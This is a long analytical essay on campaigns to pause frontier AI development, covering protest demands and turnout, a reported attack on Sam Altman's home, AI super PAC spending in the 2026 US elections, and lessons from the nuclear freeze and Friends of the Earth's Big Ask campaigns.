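The organizers chose a conditional demand because chief executives keep citing the race as their reason for not slowing down. Suppose each of two laboratories values racing while the other pauses at 3, both pausing at 2, both racing at 1, and pausing alone at 0. Each laboratory gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would get by pausing together.

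Suppose each company can promise to pause if the other does. If both promise, both pause and score 2. If only one promises, its condition is not met, so both keep racing and it scores 1, as it would have without the promise. A company that sees the outcomes this way can gain from promising and loses nothing.

This works only if the auditors can catch cheating. A rival that promised to pause and then trained a model in secret would score 3 and leave the honest company with 0. It also assumes that companies prefer a joint pause to a race, though one that expects to win may not. Getting every company to agree would also be hard. If six laboratories each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all six would agree would be only about 26%.

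This demand names its targets exactly and includes a way to check compliance, but it lacks some of the six parts of a complete demand. It does not define a frontier model, specify when a pause would end, or set a penalty for breaking the promise.

The companies had already come close to agreeing. According to the organizers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would be open to such a pause, though international coordination was a bottleneck. They had asked him for this in September 2025 and took his answer as proof that "public pressure works", though he may just as well have held that view before they asked. Amodei had said at Davos that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. In June 2026 Philstar (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the United States and China,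 to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, quotes Anthropic's statement that if ways to verify a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at the frontier did so too. Trazzi fairly objects, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, that expecting to do something is not a commitment to do it.

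Transformer argued after the March protest that "hedged demands" of this kind "can only rally so many people". Their appeal is limited because the promise requires nothing of a company until everyone has made it. A chief executive could grant the whole demand with a statement and still train the next model on schedule.

The novelist Robin Sloan joined a second march, on 11 July, because the protesters had an actual objective that "could conceivably be met". He would not have joined a march against AI in general. He may not be typical, since he had been thinking about the technology for ten years. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". The exact wording of a promise between chief executives probably did not attract the second group.

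### After Coxon's thread

By mid-September several chief executives were calling for governments to set the pace, so Trazzi changed the target. On 17 September Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. Constituents can petition a mayor, but a pause within city limits would have left companies free to train models elsewhere.

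PauseAI UK had protested at Downing Street in London two days earlier. Foot said tens of thousands of people had joined its campaign within days, and Miller gave Coxon much of the credit, saying, "Suddenly the message clicks." If the figure is right, many people who read a warning that didn't tell them what to do looked for a way to act and found a group that already had a demand.

Irreplaceable, an American organization, then attached a demand directly to Coxon's words. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* displays his line about "gambling with our lives" and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk above a button for signing "Freeze AI Now". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded Irreplaceable in August. Its 18 listed partners include the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. The organization invokes the 1982 campaign for a nuclear freeze.

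The walkout took place on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters rallied across 50 American cities and campuses to demand a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. Students in the Boston area planned to call for a national freeze and greater public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

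Two larger protests followed. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that around 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on 21 November to call for a formal moratorium, and that hundreds marched to Downing Street on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug. Mills writes for a small AI news site and does not say who counted either crowd, so both figures are less reliable than the February one. The December march had the least specific demand of any of these events. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" without naming a bill, a regulator or a date.

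### What turnout can and cannot show

| Event | Main demand | Target | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Publicly support a pause | Chief executives | About 300 |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Promise to pause if all others do | Three chief executives | A few dozen to about 200 |
| San Francisco, 11 July | The same promise | Chief executives | Low hundreds |
| San Francisco, 17 September | Declare an emergency and enforce a pause | Mayor and supervisors | About two dozen |
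| Freeze AI Now, 20 October | Freeze AI development | Congress | About two dozen in San Francisco, with other rallies in 50 cities and campuses |
| PauseAI, 21 November | A formal moratorium | Not specified in the report | About 1,000 |
| London, 5 December | More oversight and regulation | British government | Hundreds |

Attendance at the March protest is the least certain. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported seeing dozens of people outside Anthropic. Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and the organizers' event page listed 189 people as having attended. Trazzi called the protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

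The protests are weak evidence about whether clear demands draw crowds, because they differed in almost everything else. San Francisco in July could be cited as evidence that they do, and London in December, when hundreds marched for "regulation", as evidence against it. The March and July marches were on Saturdays, with weeks of notice, while the September one began at nine on a Thursday morning and its organizers had announced it that week. London's marches also had partners with their own members.

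PauseAI's central demand has hardly changed, but its British group grew from two people in 2023 to a few dozen in the summer of 2025 and about 300 in February 2026. The demand therefore cannot explain the growth. Better organization, new allies and more alarming news are likelier causes. A clear demand may still have been necessary, but it was not enough on its own.

PauseAI UK could now run a randomized test of whether naming a specific measure in an invitation raises turnout. It could invite 40,000 supporters to the same protest, sending a randomly chosen half an invitation that names a measure and the other half a general one. If 200 people came from the general half, the group would have a good chance of detecting an increase to 260 in the other half. Marchers would have to check in on arrival, and organizers would have to keep to the random assignment even if they preferred one version.

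### Why a data centre is easier to oppose

The Pennsylvania petition described earlier gathered over 1,800 signatures and reportedly stopped a data centre. It seems to have achieved far more for the effort than any of these marches, though it had several advantages besides a clear demand.

A local campaign usually targets a body that can act alone, such as a council or zoning board, which can refuse a permit without waiting for China to act. The hearing date is often known in advance, so residents know when they need to sign by. Officials also live among the people who signed and, unlike Altman, need their votes, since a few hundred angry households can decide a local election.

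People living beside a proposed data center also have a different personal stake from marchers, because they expect the noise, water use or higher electricity bills to affect their own homes, whatever they think of superintelligence. They can easily tell if they have succeeded, because the building does not go up. Marchers would need auditors to confirm that a company had paused, even if its chief executive promised to do so.

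Protests against data centres do not always draw large crowds. About 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital over data centres in February 2026, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. More people joined the London march that month. To learn how much the clear demand contributed in Pennsylvania, researchers would have to compare that petition with other local ones that had the same kind of target and deadline but asked only for "responsible development".

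A company whose project is cancelled may build in the next county, and it will still train the model. A campaigner worried about extinction could therefore win many of these fights without slowing frontier AI development much, though the campaigns might leave behind organized residents who would listen to a broader demand.

### What protests change

Da Rui and Fournes describe protests as signals of how large and serious a constituency is, and PauseAI does not expect a march to persuade anyone by argument. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought a movement impresses politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February, they write, the member of the European Parliament Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

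Two Belgian political scientists, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, tested Tilly's idea in 2017. They showed elected politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited to vary each of the four qualities. Size and unity, meaning agreement among the protesters, had the most effect on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. This is the closest research comes to showing that a clear demand helps, since a crowd with one demand looks united. But a crowd could be just as united behind a vague slogan, and the experiment measured politicians' stated reactions to a news clip rather than their later actions.

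Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a protest changes opinion or only reveals it. In 2013 the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues tested this by comparing rainy and dry places on 15 April 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people away in some places for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, members of Congress voted more conservatively, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. But the rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and belonged to a movement that went on to contest elections, so AI campaigners cannot assume that a march of 300 has a proportional effect.

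A disruptive group with a specific demand can succeed even if the public dislikes it. The public disapproved when Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that, according to the lab's research, the protests greatly raised the issue's profile, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Insulate Britain itself had declared its campaign a failure. The moderate groups could benefit because they had insulation policies for officials to adopt.

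### Violence and lawful outlets

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing other AI executives' home addresses. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years.

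PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It already forbade its members to break the law. Fortune (2026) reports that Holly Elmore, the founder of its American branch, had expelled two activists who favoured illegal civil disobedience. They then founded a separate group, Stop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that one of the two had threatened to kill people there. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence then too.

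Some people fear that extreme warnings make such attacks more likely. Someone who believes a warning that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone may conclude that hurting one of them is justified, even if the person who gave the warning rejects that conclusion.

Campaigners make the opposite argument, in favor of organizing. Transformer suggests that political work gives angry people a more structured outlet, and da Rui and Fournes warn that without an organized public, concern will find "more hostile outlets". On this view, a message is dangerous when it frightens people and leaves them nothing to do. Coxon's thread would fit that description, although it did not encourage anything unlawful.

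There is no good evidence for either claim. The suspect had found a lawful group, and this did not prevent the attack he is accused of, but posting in a chat room is very different from being given a job in a campaign. Transformer notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might expect if existential warnings reliably radicalized people. However, climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of companies could kill everyone within ten years. Many who celebrated the attack online seemed angry at billionaires and uninterested in superintelligence, so sympathy for it may have sources other than extinction warnings.

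Attacks are also too rare for their number to show soon whether lawful organizing reduces them. If they happened at random about once a year on average, the chance of a year without one would be 37%. If lawful organizing halved the rate, the chance would be 61%, so a year without an attack could easily occur either way.

Researchers know somewhat more about how violence affects a cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American civil rights protests between 1960 and 1972. He found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections, while violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. He studied mass protests and riots, and an attack by one person may have a smaller effect or none. But nothing in his findings suggests that a petrol bomb attack would make a pause in AI development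 more likely.

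## Elections: turning concern about AI into a vote

In 1964, Americans who cared about civil rights could choose between Lyndon Johnson, who had signed the Civil Rights Act, and Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it. Voters who worry about AI have rarely had such a clear choice. Public concern puts electoral pressure on a politician only if some voters care enough to change their vote, the candidates have taken different positions, and voters know which candidate holds which position. If any of these conditions is missing, a politician can ignore a large majority with little risk of losing votes.

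### Why 70% can matter less than 3%

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district where 70% support stricter AI rules. Candidate A opposes the rules and leads candidate B, who supports them, by 51,000 votes to 49,000. At least 21,000 of A's voters must want the rules. If they all choose a candidate based on prices or health care instead, A still wins.

Now suppose that 3% of voters, or 3,000 people, want the rules and decide on that issue alone. If they had been split between the candidates like everyone else, 1,530 of them switch from A to B, and B wins by 50,530 to 49,470.

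Opponents of regulation can vote on the issue too. Suppose only 2,000 of the 3,000 want the rules and the other 1,000 oppose them. Then 1,020 people switch to B, 490 switch to A, and A wins by 940 votes. A campaign therefore needs to know the balance of opinion among people who would switch, which may differ from the balance in the whole electorate. In a district that A leads by 20 points, 3% of voters could not change the result.

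*Salience* is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, especially when they vote. Most polls about AI measure support or dislike rather than salience. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, but someone can dislike AI that much and still vote based on the cost of rent. To measure salience, a pollster could ask people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting answers, or ask whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred over AI policy. Halfway through the 2026 campaign, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

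### Willing to sign, but not signing

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in Germany, Italy and the United States shortly before the 2024 American election to learn whether voters cared about AI and automation. Parties in these countries hardly mentioned either in their platforms or on social media, but 64% of respondents in the control group wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on Change.org.

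Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably put some people off. Changing one's vote is a bigger step than clicking a link, so the share who would do that over AI may have been even smaller.

The study also included a preregistered experiment in which some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, he or she promised to protect workers from it, and in the balanced version, to do both. The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced willingness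 to sign by 3 points, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5.

The pessimistic statement, which was the most like a warning, described a danger and promised a response, but its readers were no more willing to sign than people who had read nothing. This is some evidence against the expectation that offering a remedy turns concern into action. The abstract's conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is still too broad, because this statement did not reduce it.

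Battiston and colleagues think their findings help explain why parties kept quiet. Populist parties gain little from an extreme position if most people prefer a balanced one, and no party can tell who will eventually win or lose from AI. They worry that this silence could discourage people from taking part in politics. These are interpretations, since the experiment did not vary whether real parties took a position.

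About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again, and the effects on policy views had disappeared. About a quarter of them had looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation. People who return for a second survey are probably more interested in its subject than average, so most voters will not learn a candidate's position unless someone tells them.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

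Two networks of super PACs tried to influence which candidates won. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both have separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

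Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million between August and December 2025. It then reported another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026. Both networks have claimed much more than their super PACs have disclosed.

| Network | Raised by its super PACs | Claimed by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.5 million by March 2026 | More than $140 million by April, including affiliated groups |
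| Public First | $12.9 million by the autumn | $80 million by the end of June, for its parent nonprofit |

The claims come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both networks include nonprofits that do not have to disclose their donors, so the claims may be true, but outsiders cannot check them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* found that Leading the Future itself had raised nothing more by 30 June.

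Nearly all of the disclosed $75.5 million came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

Public First's three super PACs spent $23.3 million, about $10 million more than they had raised, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White that tracks technology companies' election spending. Their parent nonprofit, Public First Action, presumably covered most of the difference.

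Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and says that neither donation can be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first donation as support for a group that backs candidates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC.

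Voters did not necessarily learn much about AI from this spending. Many of the early ads were about immigration enforcement, Trump or health care. Such ads may help a candidate win, but they give the winner little reason to think voters care about AI.

### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million supporting him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) adds that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million more. Together these sums are close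 to the $27 million total in Rogelberg (2026).

Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted stricter rules could reasonably have chosen either man, so the result was not evidence of whether voters wanted them. In his victory speech, Lasher mocked the "two big AI companies" for taking such an interest in the seat.

Both sides had reasons to play down the defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But about $15 million of advertising also supported Bores, which could explain much of his rise. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's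 loss.

Bores had warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. The attacks could do so even if they changed few votes, since a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill may remember only that Bores sponsored one and lost. But legislators could also look at Utah, where, after months of public defiance over AI safety, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest that same month.

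### What happened in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto groups supplied most of the $250 million in the title. The table uses White's figures for races that involved AI money.

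| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly from Leading the Future's network | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
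| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. They beat Republicans whom the industry supported, but also Marques, whom Public First supported. A candidate's party therefore explains these results better than which side of the AI dispute paid for the advertising.

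Democrats also did well where there was little or no AI spending. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that James Talarico became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988, although Musk had spent more than $200 million trying to defeat him. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that Talarico had called for stricter rules on AI and data centres. But with a national swing that large, he might have won without mentioning either.

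AI is more likely to have influenced the South Carolina race than any other. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", so voters had a chance to learn that the two differed on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats more generally. Researchers could test whether the issue hurt Graham by comparing her vote with that of other Republicans on the same ballot. If she fell further behind them in counties with a proposed data centre than elsewhere, the issue probably lost her votes.

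Some scepticism about both networks is reasonable. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect on general-election voters was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot simply choose their usual party.

Super PACs' win rates are no better as evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the crypto network Fairshake inflated its record by backing favourites. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and, according to Stan, spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

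Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. This was the election's clearest result on anything related to AI, because people voted on the issue itself. But it is better evidence that voters oppose data centres than that the issue matters much to them. A Republican could vote against a data centre and still vote for every Republican on the ballot, so nobody had to choose between the issue and their party.

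### What voters can ask a candidate for

Voters who want candidates to differ on AI safety itself can ask them to sign a pledge or support a named bill, or can publish a scorecard. A pledge suits challengers, who have no voting record in Congress. It should be specific enough that some candidates will refuse to sign. A candidate who promises to vote for compulsory independent tests before a company uses its most powerful models may have to explain that to donors, whereas anyone can promise to support "safe AI". Bores and Lasher might both have signed such a specific pledge, which would have given voters something to hold the winner to, though it would not have helped them choose between the two.

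A scorecard grades politicians on what they have already done, and Congress has held few useful votes on AI. The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws would all have earned the same grade. A scorecard could use cosponsorship of a bill instead, but nearly every senator would have failed one based on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The text of the Sanders–Casar Act came out only six weeks before the election, which left little time to collect candidates' positions on it.

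Some groups published voter guides in 2026 that tracked political spending instead of candidates' positions. Common Dreams describes AI Money Watch, a website by the campaign group Demand Progress that showed which candidates Leading the Future had supported or opposed in 21 races. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covered 17 committees. A Manhattan voter could learn from such a guide that the industry opposed Bores, but not that Lasher also wanted AI safety rules. Public First Action supported candidates it considered committed to regulation, but voters cannot learn from an endorsement what a candidate has promised to do.

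Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in April 2026 that only law can prevent extinction. He had written in TIME in 2023 that he expected everyone on Earth to die if *somebody* built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. If that is right, one company's decision to stop wouldn't save anyone, and neither would an attack on an executive, because the other companies would carry on unless a law stopped them.

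His argument supports voting only to the extent that votes lead to such laws. An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so voters would also have to ask candidates to support an international agreement. Americans will next elect a full House in November 2028. Someone who expects superintelligence before then has more reason to write to the members who have just been elected.

### The risk of tying AI safety to one party

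Campaigners need candidates to disagree, but if the disagreement follows party lines, they may lose the support of half the country. Once voters associate a policy with one party, many supporters of the other will oppose it without considering the danger. The policy then advances only when the party that backs it is in power, and the next government can repeal it. This could defeat a ban meant to be permanent or a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate.

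There are signs that this has begun. Trump called the danger a hoax, and the Democrats who won Congress say AI's pace requires action. By July, Citation Needed had recorded that about 75% of Public First's spending supported Democrats, though much of that went to the Bores primary. Leading the Future had split its support more evenly, with $9.3 million for Republicans and $7.2 million for Democrats, but it had spent another $8 million opposing Democrats.

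Campaigners may not be able to prevent polarization, because their opponents can cause it too. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The group was trying to make Republicans see regulation as a left-wing project, despite what Hawley and Bannon had said about it. The Republican candidate lost, but he might also have lost without the advertisement.

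Battiston and colleagues found little sign of polarization in 2024. Responses to the statements did not differ significantly by political ideology, and people who already had a view tended to move away from it. But the fictitious politician in their experiment belonged to no party. A new experiment could attribute the same statement to a Democrat, a Republican or a politician with no stated party. If Republicans supported a safety test less when a Democrat proposed it, campaigners would know how much support they could lose by letting one party lead.

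Primaries can make candidates compete on AI without dividing the parties. New York Democrats chose between two supporters of AI safety, and Fiefia won as a Republican in Utah. Fewer people vote in primaries, so a committed group has more influence. If 1,500 of the 3,000 committed voters in the earlier example voted in a primary with a turnout of 25,000, they would cast 6% of the votes. An analyst told GZERO Media to watch whether a politician who emphasizes AI comes to dominate either party, "much like Trump on trade". Such a politician could make AI far more salient than any pledge could, but would also tie the issue to one person and to whatever else voters thought of them.

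## What earlier movements show about specific demands

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent for today's demands to pause AI, because it gave people one short demand to make about a danger that could kill everyone. In 1982 its supporters filled Central Park, and the freeze lost a vote in the House of Representatives by only 204 to 202. The Democratic Party put a freeze in its 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan beat the party's candidate in 49 states. Historians still argue about what the campaign achieved.

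### A text written for the majority

By 1979 several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, thought they would win far more support if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Forsberg first paired the freeze with a policy of non-intervention abroad, then dropped the second goal. She told a meeting in December 1979 that if the groups made their moratorium bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

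Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published by four organizations in April 1980, asked both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Because it was bilateral, opponents could not easily accuse supporters of wanting America to disarm alone. The organizers of the 2026 Freeze AI Now walkout borrowed the name but apparently not the bilateral demand, since marchers asked Congress for a pause without making it conditional on China doing the same.

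The simplicity of the nuclear freeze proposal left gaps. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, nobody had produced an authoritative, detailed version even by the mid-1980s. One difficulty was aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and supporters suggested three different ways of handling them.

### Local votes and a rally

Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups, then larger organizations and the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait, and in November 1980 they put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts and won 59% of the vote. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day.

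Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, explains that the nuclear freeze ballot question told state officials to support a resolution urging the White House to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. The state officials, the White House and the Soviet Union could each refuse. But a local vote gave supporters a date to work towards and a result they could count, and other places copied it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. That autumn it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% of Americans in favour.

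On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for the freeze in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Wittner calls it the largest political rally in American history to that date.

### How the freeze lost its meaning in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had already introduced a freeze resolution that March. It was looser than Forsberg's text, since it left the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. Reagan rejected it and endorsed a rival resolution that also called for a freeze, but at "equal and sharply reduced levels" and only after both sides had cut their weapons. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) observed in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, that the argument was now less about whether to freeze than about whether the freeze or the cuts should come first. In August 1982 the House chose the rival version by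 those two votes.

White House files suggest that officials borrowed the word "freeze" on purpose. Maar quotes a presidential aide, James Cicconi, who argued that the administration would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted "freeze language". The administration also opened talks with the Soviet Union, where it proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, adds that the administration used the issues of abortion and school prayer to separate the campaign's religious supporters from its secular organizers.

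The House returned to the freeze in 1983, after Democrats gained seats. In March it voted 215 to 209 to reject an amendment that would have let Reagan choose between the freeze and his own plan, according to the newspaper report *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. On 4 May, after 42 hours of debate, it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

By then opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One would cancel the freeze if reductions did not follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time". Another, recorded in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), allowed the United States to keep modernizing and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution was also non-binding. MacKay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that the Republican leader compared understanding it to embracing "50 pounds of jello".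 In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the amendment about reductions and called most of the rest inconsistent. The Senate voted down a freeze that October.

A representative could therefore vote for the freeze and also for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In December 1983 the campaign tried to prevent this by asking Congress to withhold money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. The National Academies found that this more specific demand reduced the number of supporters in Congress, because members could no longer back both the freeze and the MX. Supporting the new demand committed a member to more than voting for the freeze had.

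A separate campaign against the MX missile alone did better. Cortright, who ran the peace group SANE at the time and so is not a neutral judge, credits the campaign with helping to cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50. Congress had to approve money for the MX every year, so opponents always had another vote to prepare for.

### Did Washington and Moscow step back?

Irreplaceable, which organized the 2026 walkout, tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." The order of events does not support this. Relations got worse in 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks over new American missiles in Europe. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The first major arms treaty after the rally, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles,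 came five and a half years later, in December 1987.

Wittner makes the best case for a weaker claim, that the freeze movement influenced Reagan. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later said that officials had seen the freeze as a threat to their weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. The rally cannot have caused the April statement, which came eight weeks earlier, but the Vermont votes and the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution could have. Wittner also argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, took ideas from Western disarmament groups.

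President George H. W. Bush gave the opposite account in 1992, saying his side had ignored the "nuclear freeze crowd" and that military strength had worked. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner replies that Gorbachev and other Soviet leaders denied being intimidated by American power. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because the arms buildup continued and the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election. Reagan had also supported abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so he may not have needed protesters to give him the idea. Maar considers the movement effective but thinks that politicians diluted its demand and that Reagan took its momentum in 1983 with his plan for a missile shield.

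There is good evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign changed how Reagan spoke, and the campaign probably made him more eager to negotiate. It is much harder to credit the campaign with the arms treaties, which also needed Gorbachev. The treaties cut the number of weapons, as Reagan had proposed, without starting with the freeze that the campaign wanted.

### One bill and one request to each MP

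The Big Ask, a British campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, had a clearer result. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace the campaign to a stairwell conversation in late 2004 between two of the group's campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams. Childs helped run the campaign, so the account is partly an insider's.

Britain was about to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010. Worthington thought that any target for a single year was badly designed. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and must reach 80 in year five. If it waits until the last year to make the cut, it emits 480 units in total. If it cuts four units every year, it emits 440. Both paths meet the target, but a limit on total emissions could rule out the first. She wanted the law to set such limits, called carbon budgets.

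In public, Friends of the Earth made a simpler demand, for a law to cut emissions by 3% every year. Williams wrote a two-page draft bill, and senior backbenchers from three parties presented it to Parliament in April 2005, about seven weeks before the campaign's public launch. Friends of the Earth deliberately did not say how the government should make the cuts. It did not even rule out nuclear power, because an argument about that would have driven away supporters.

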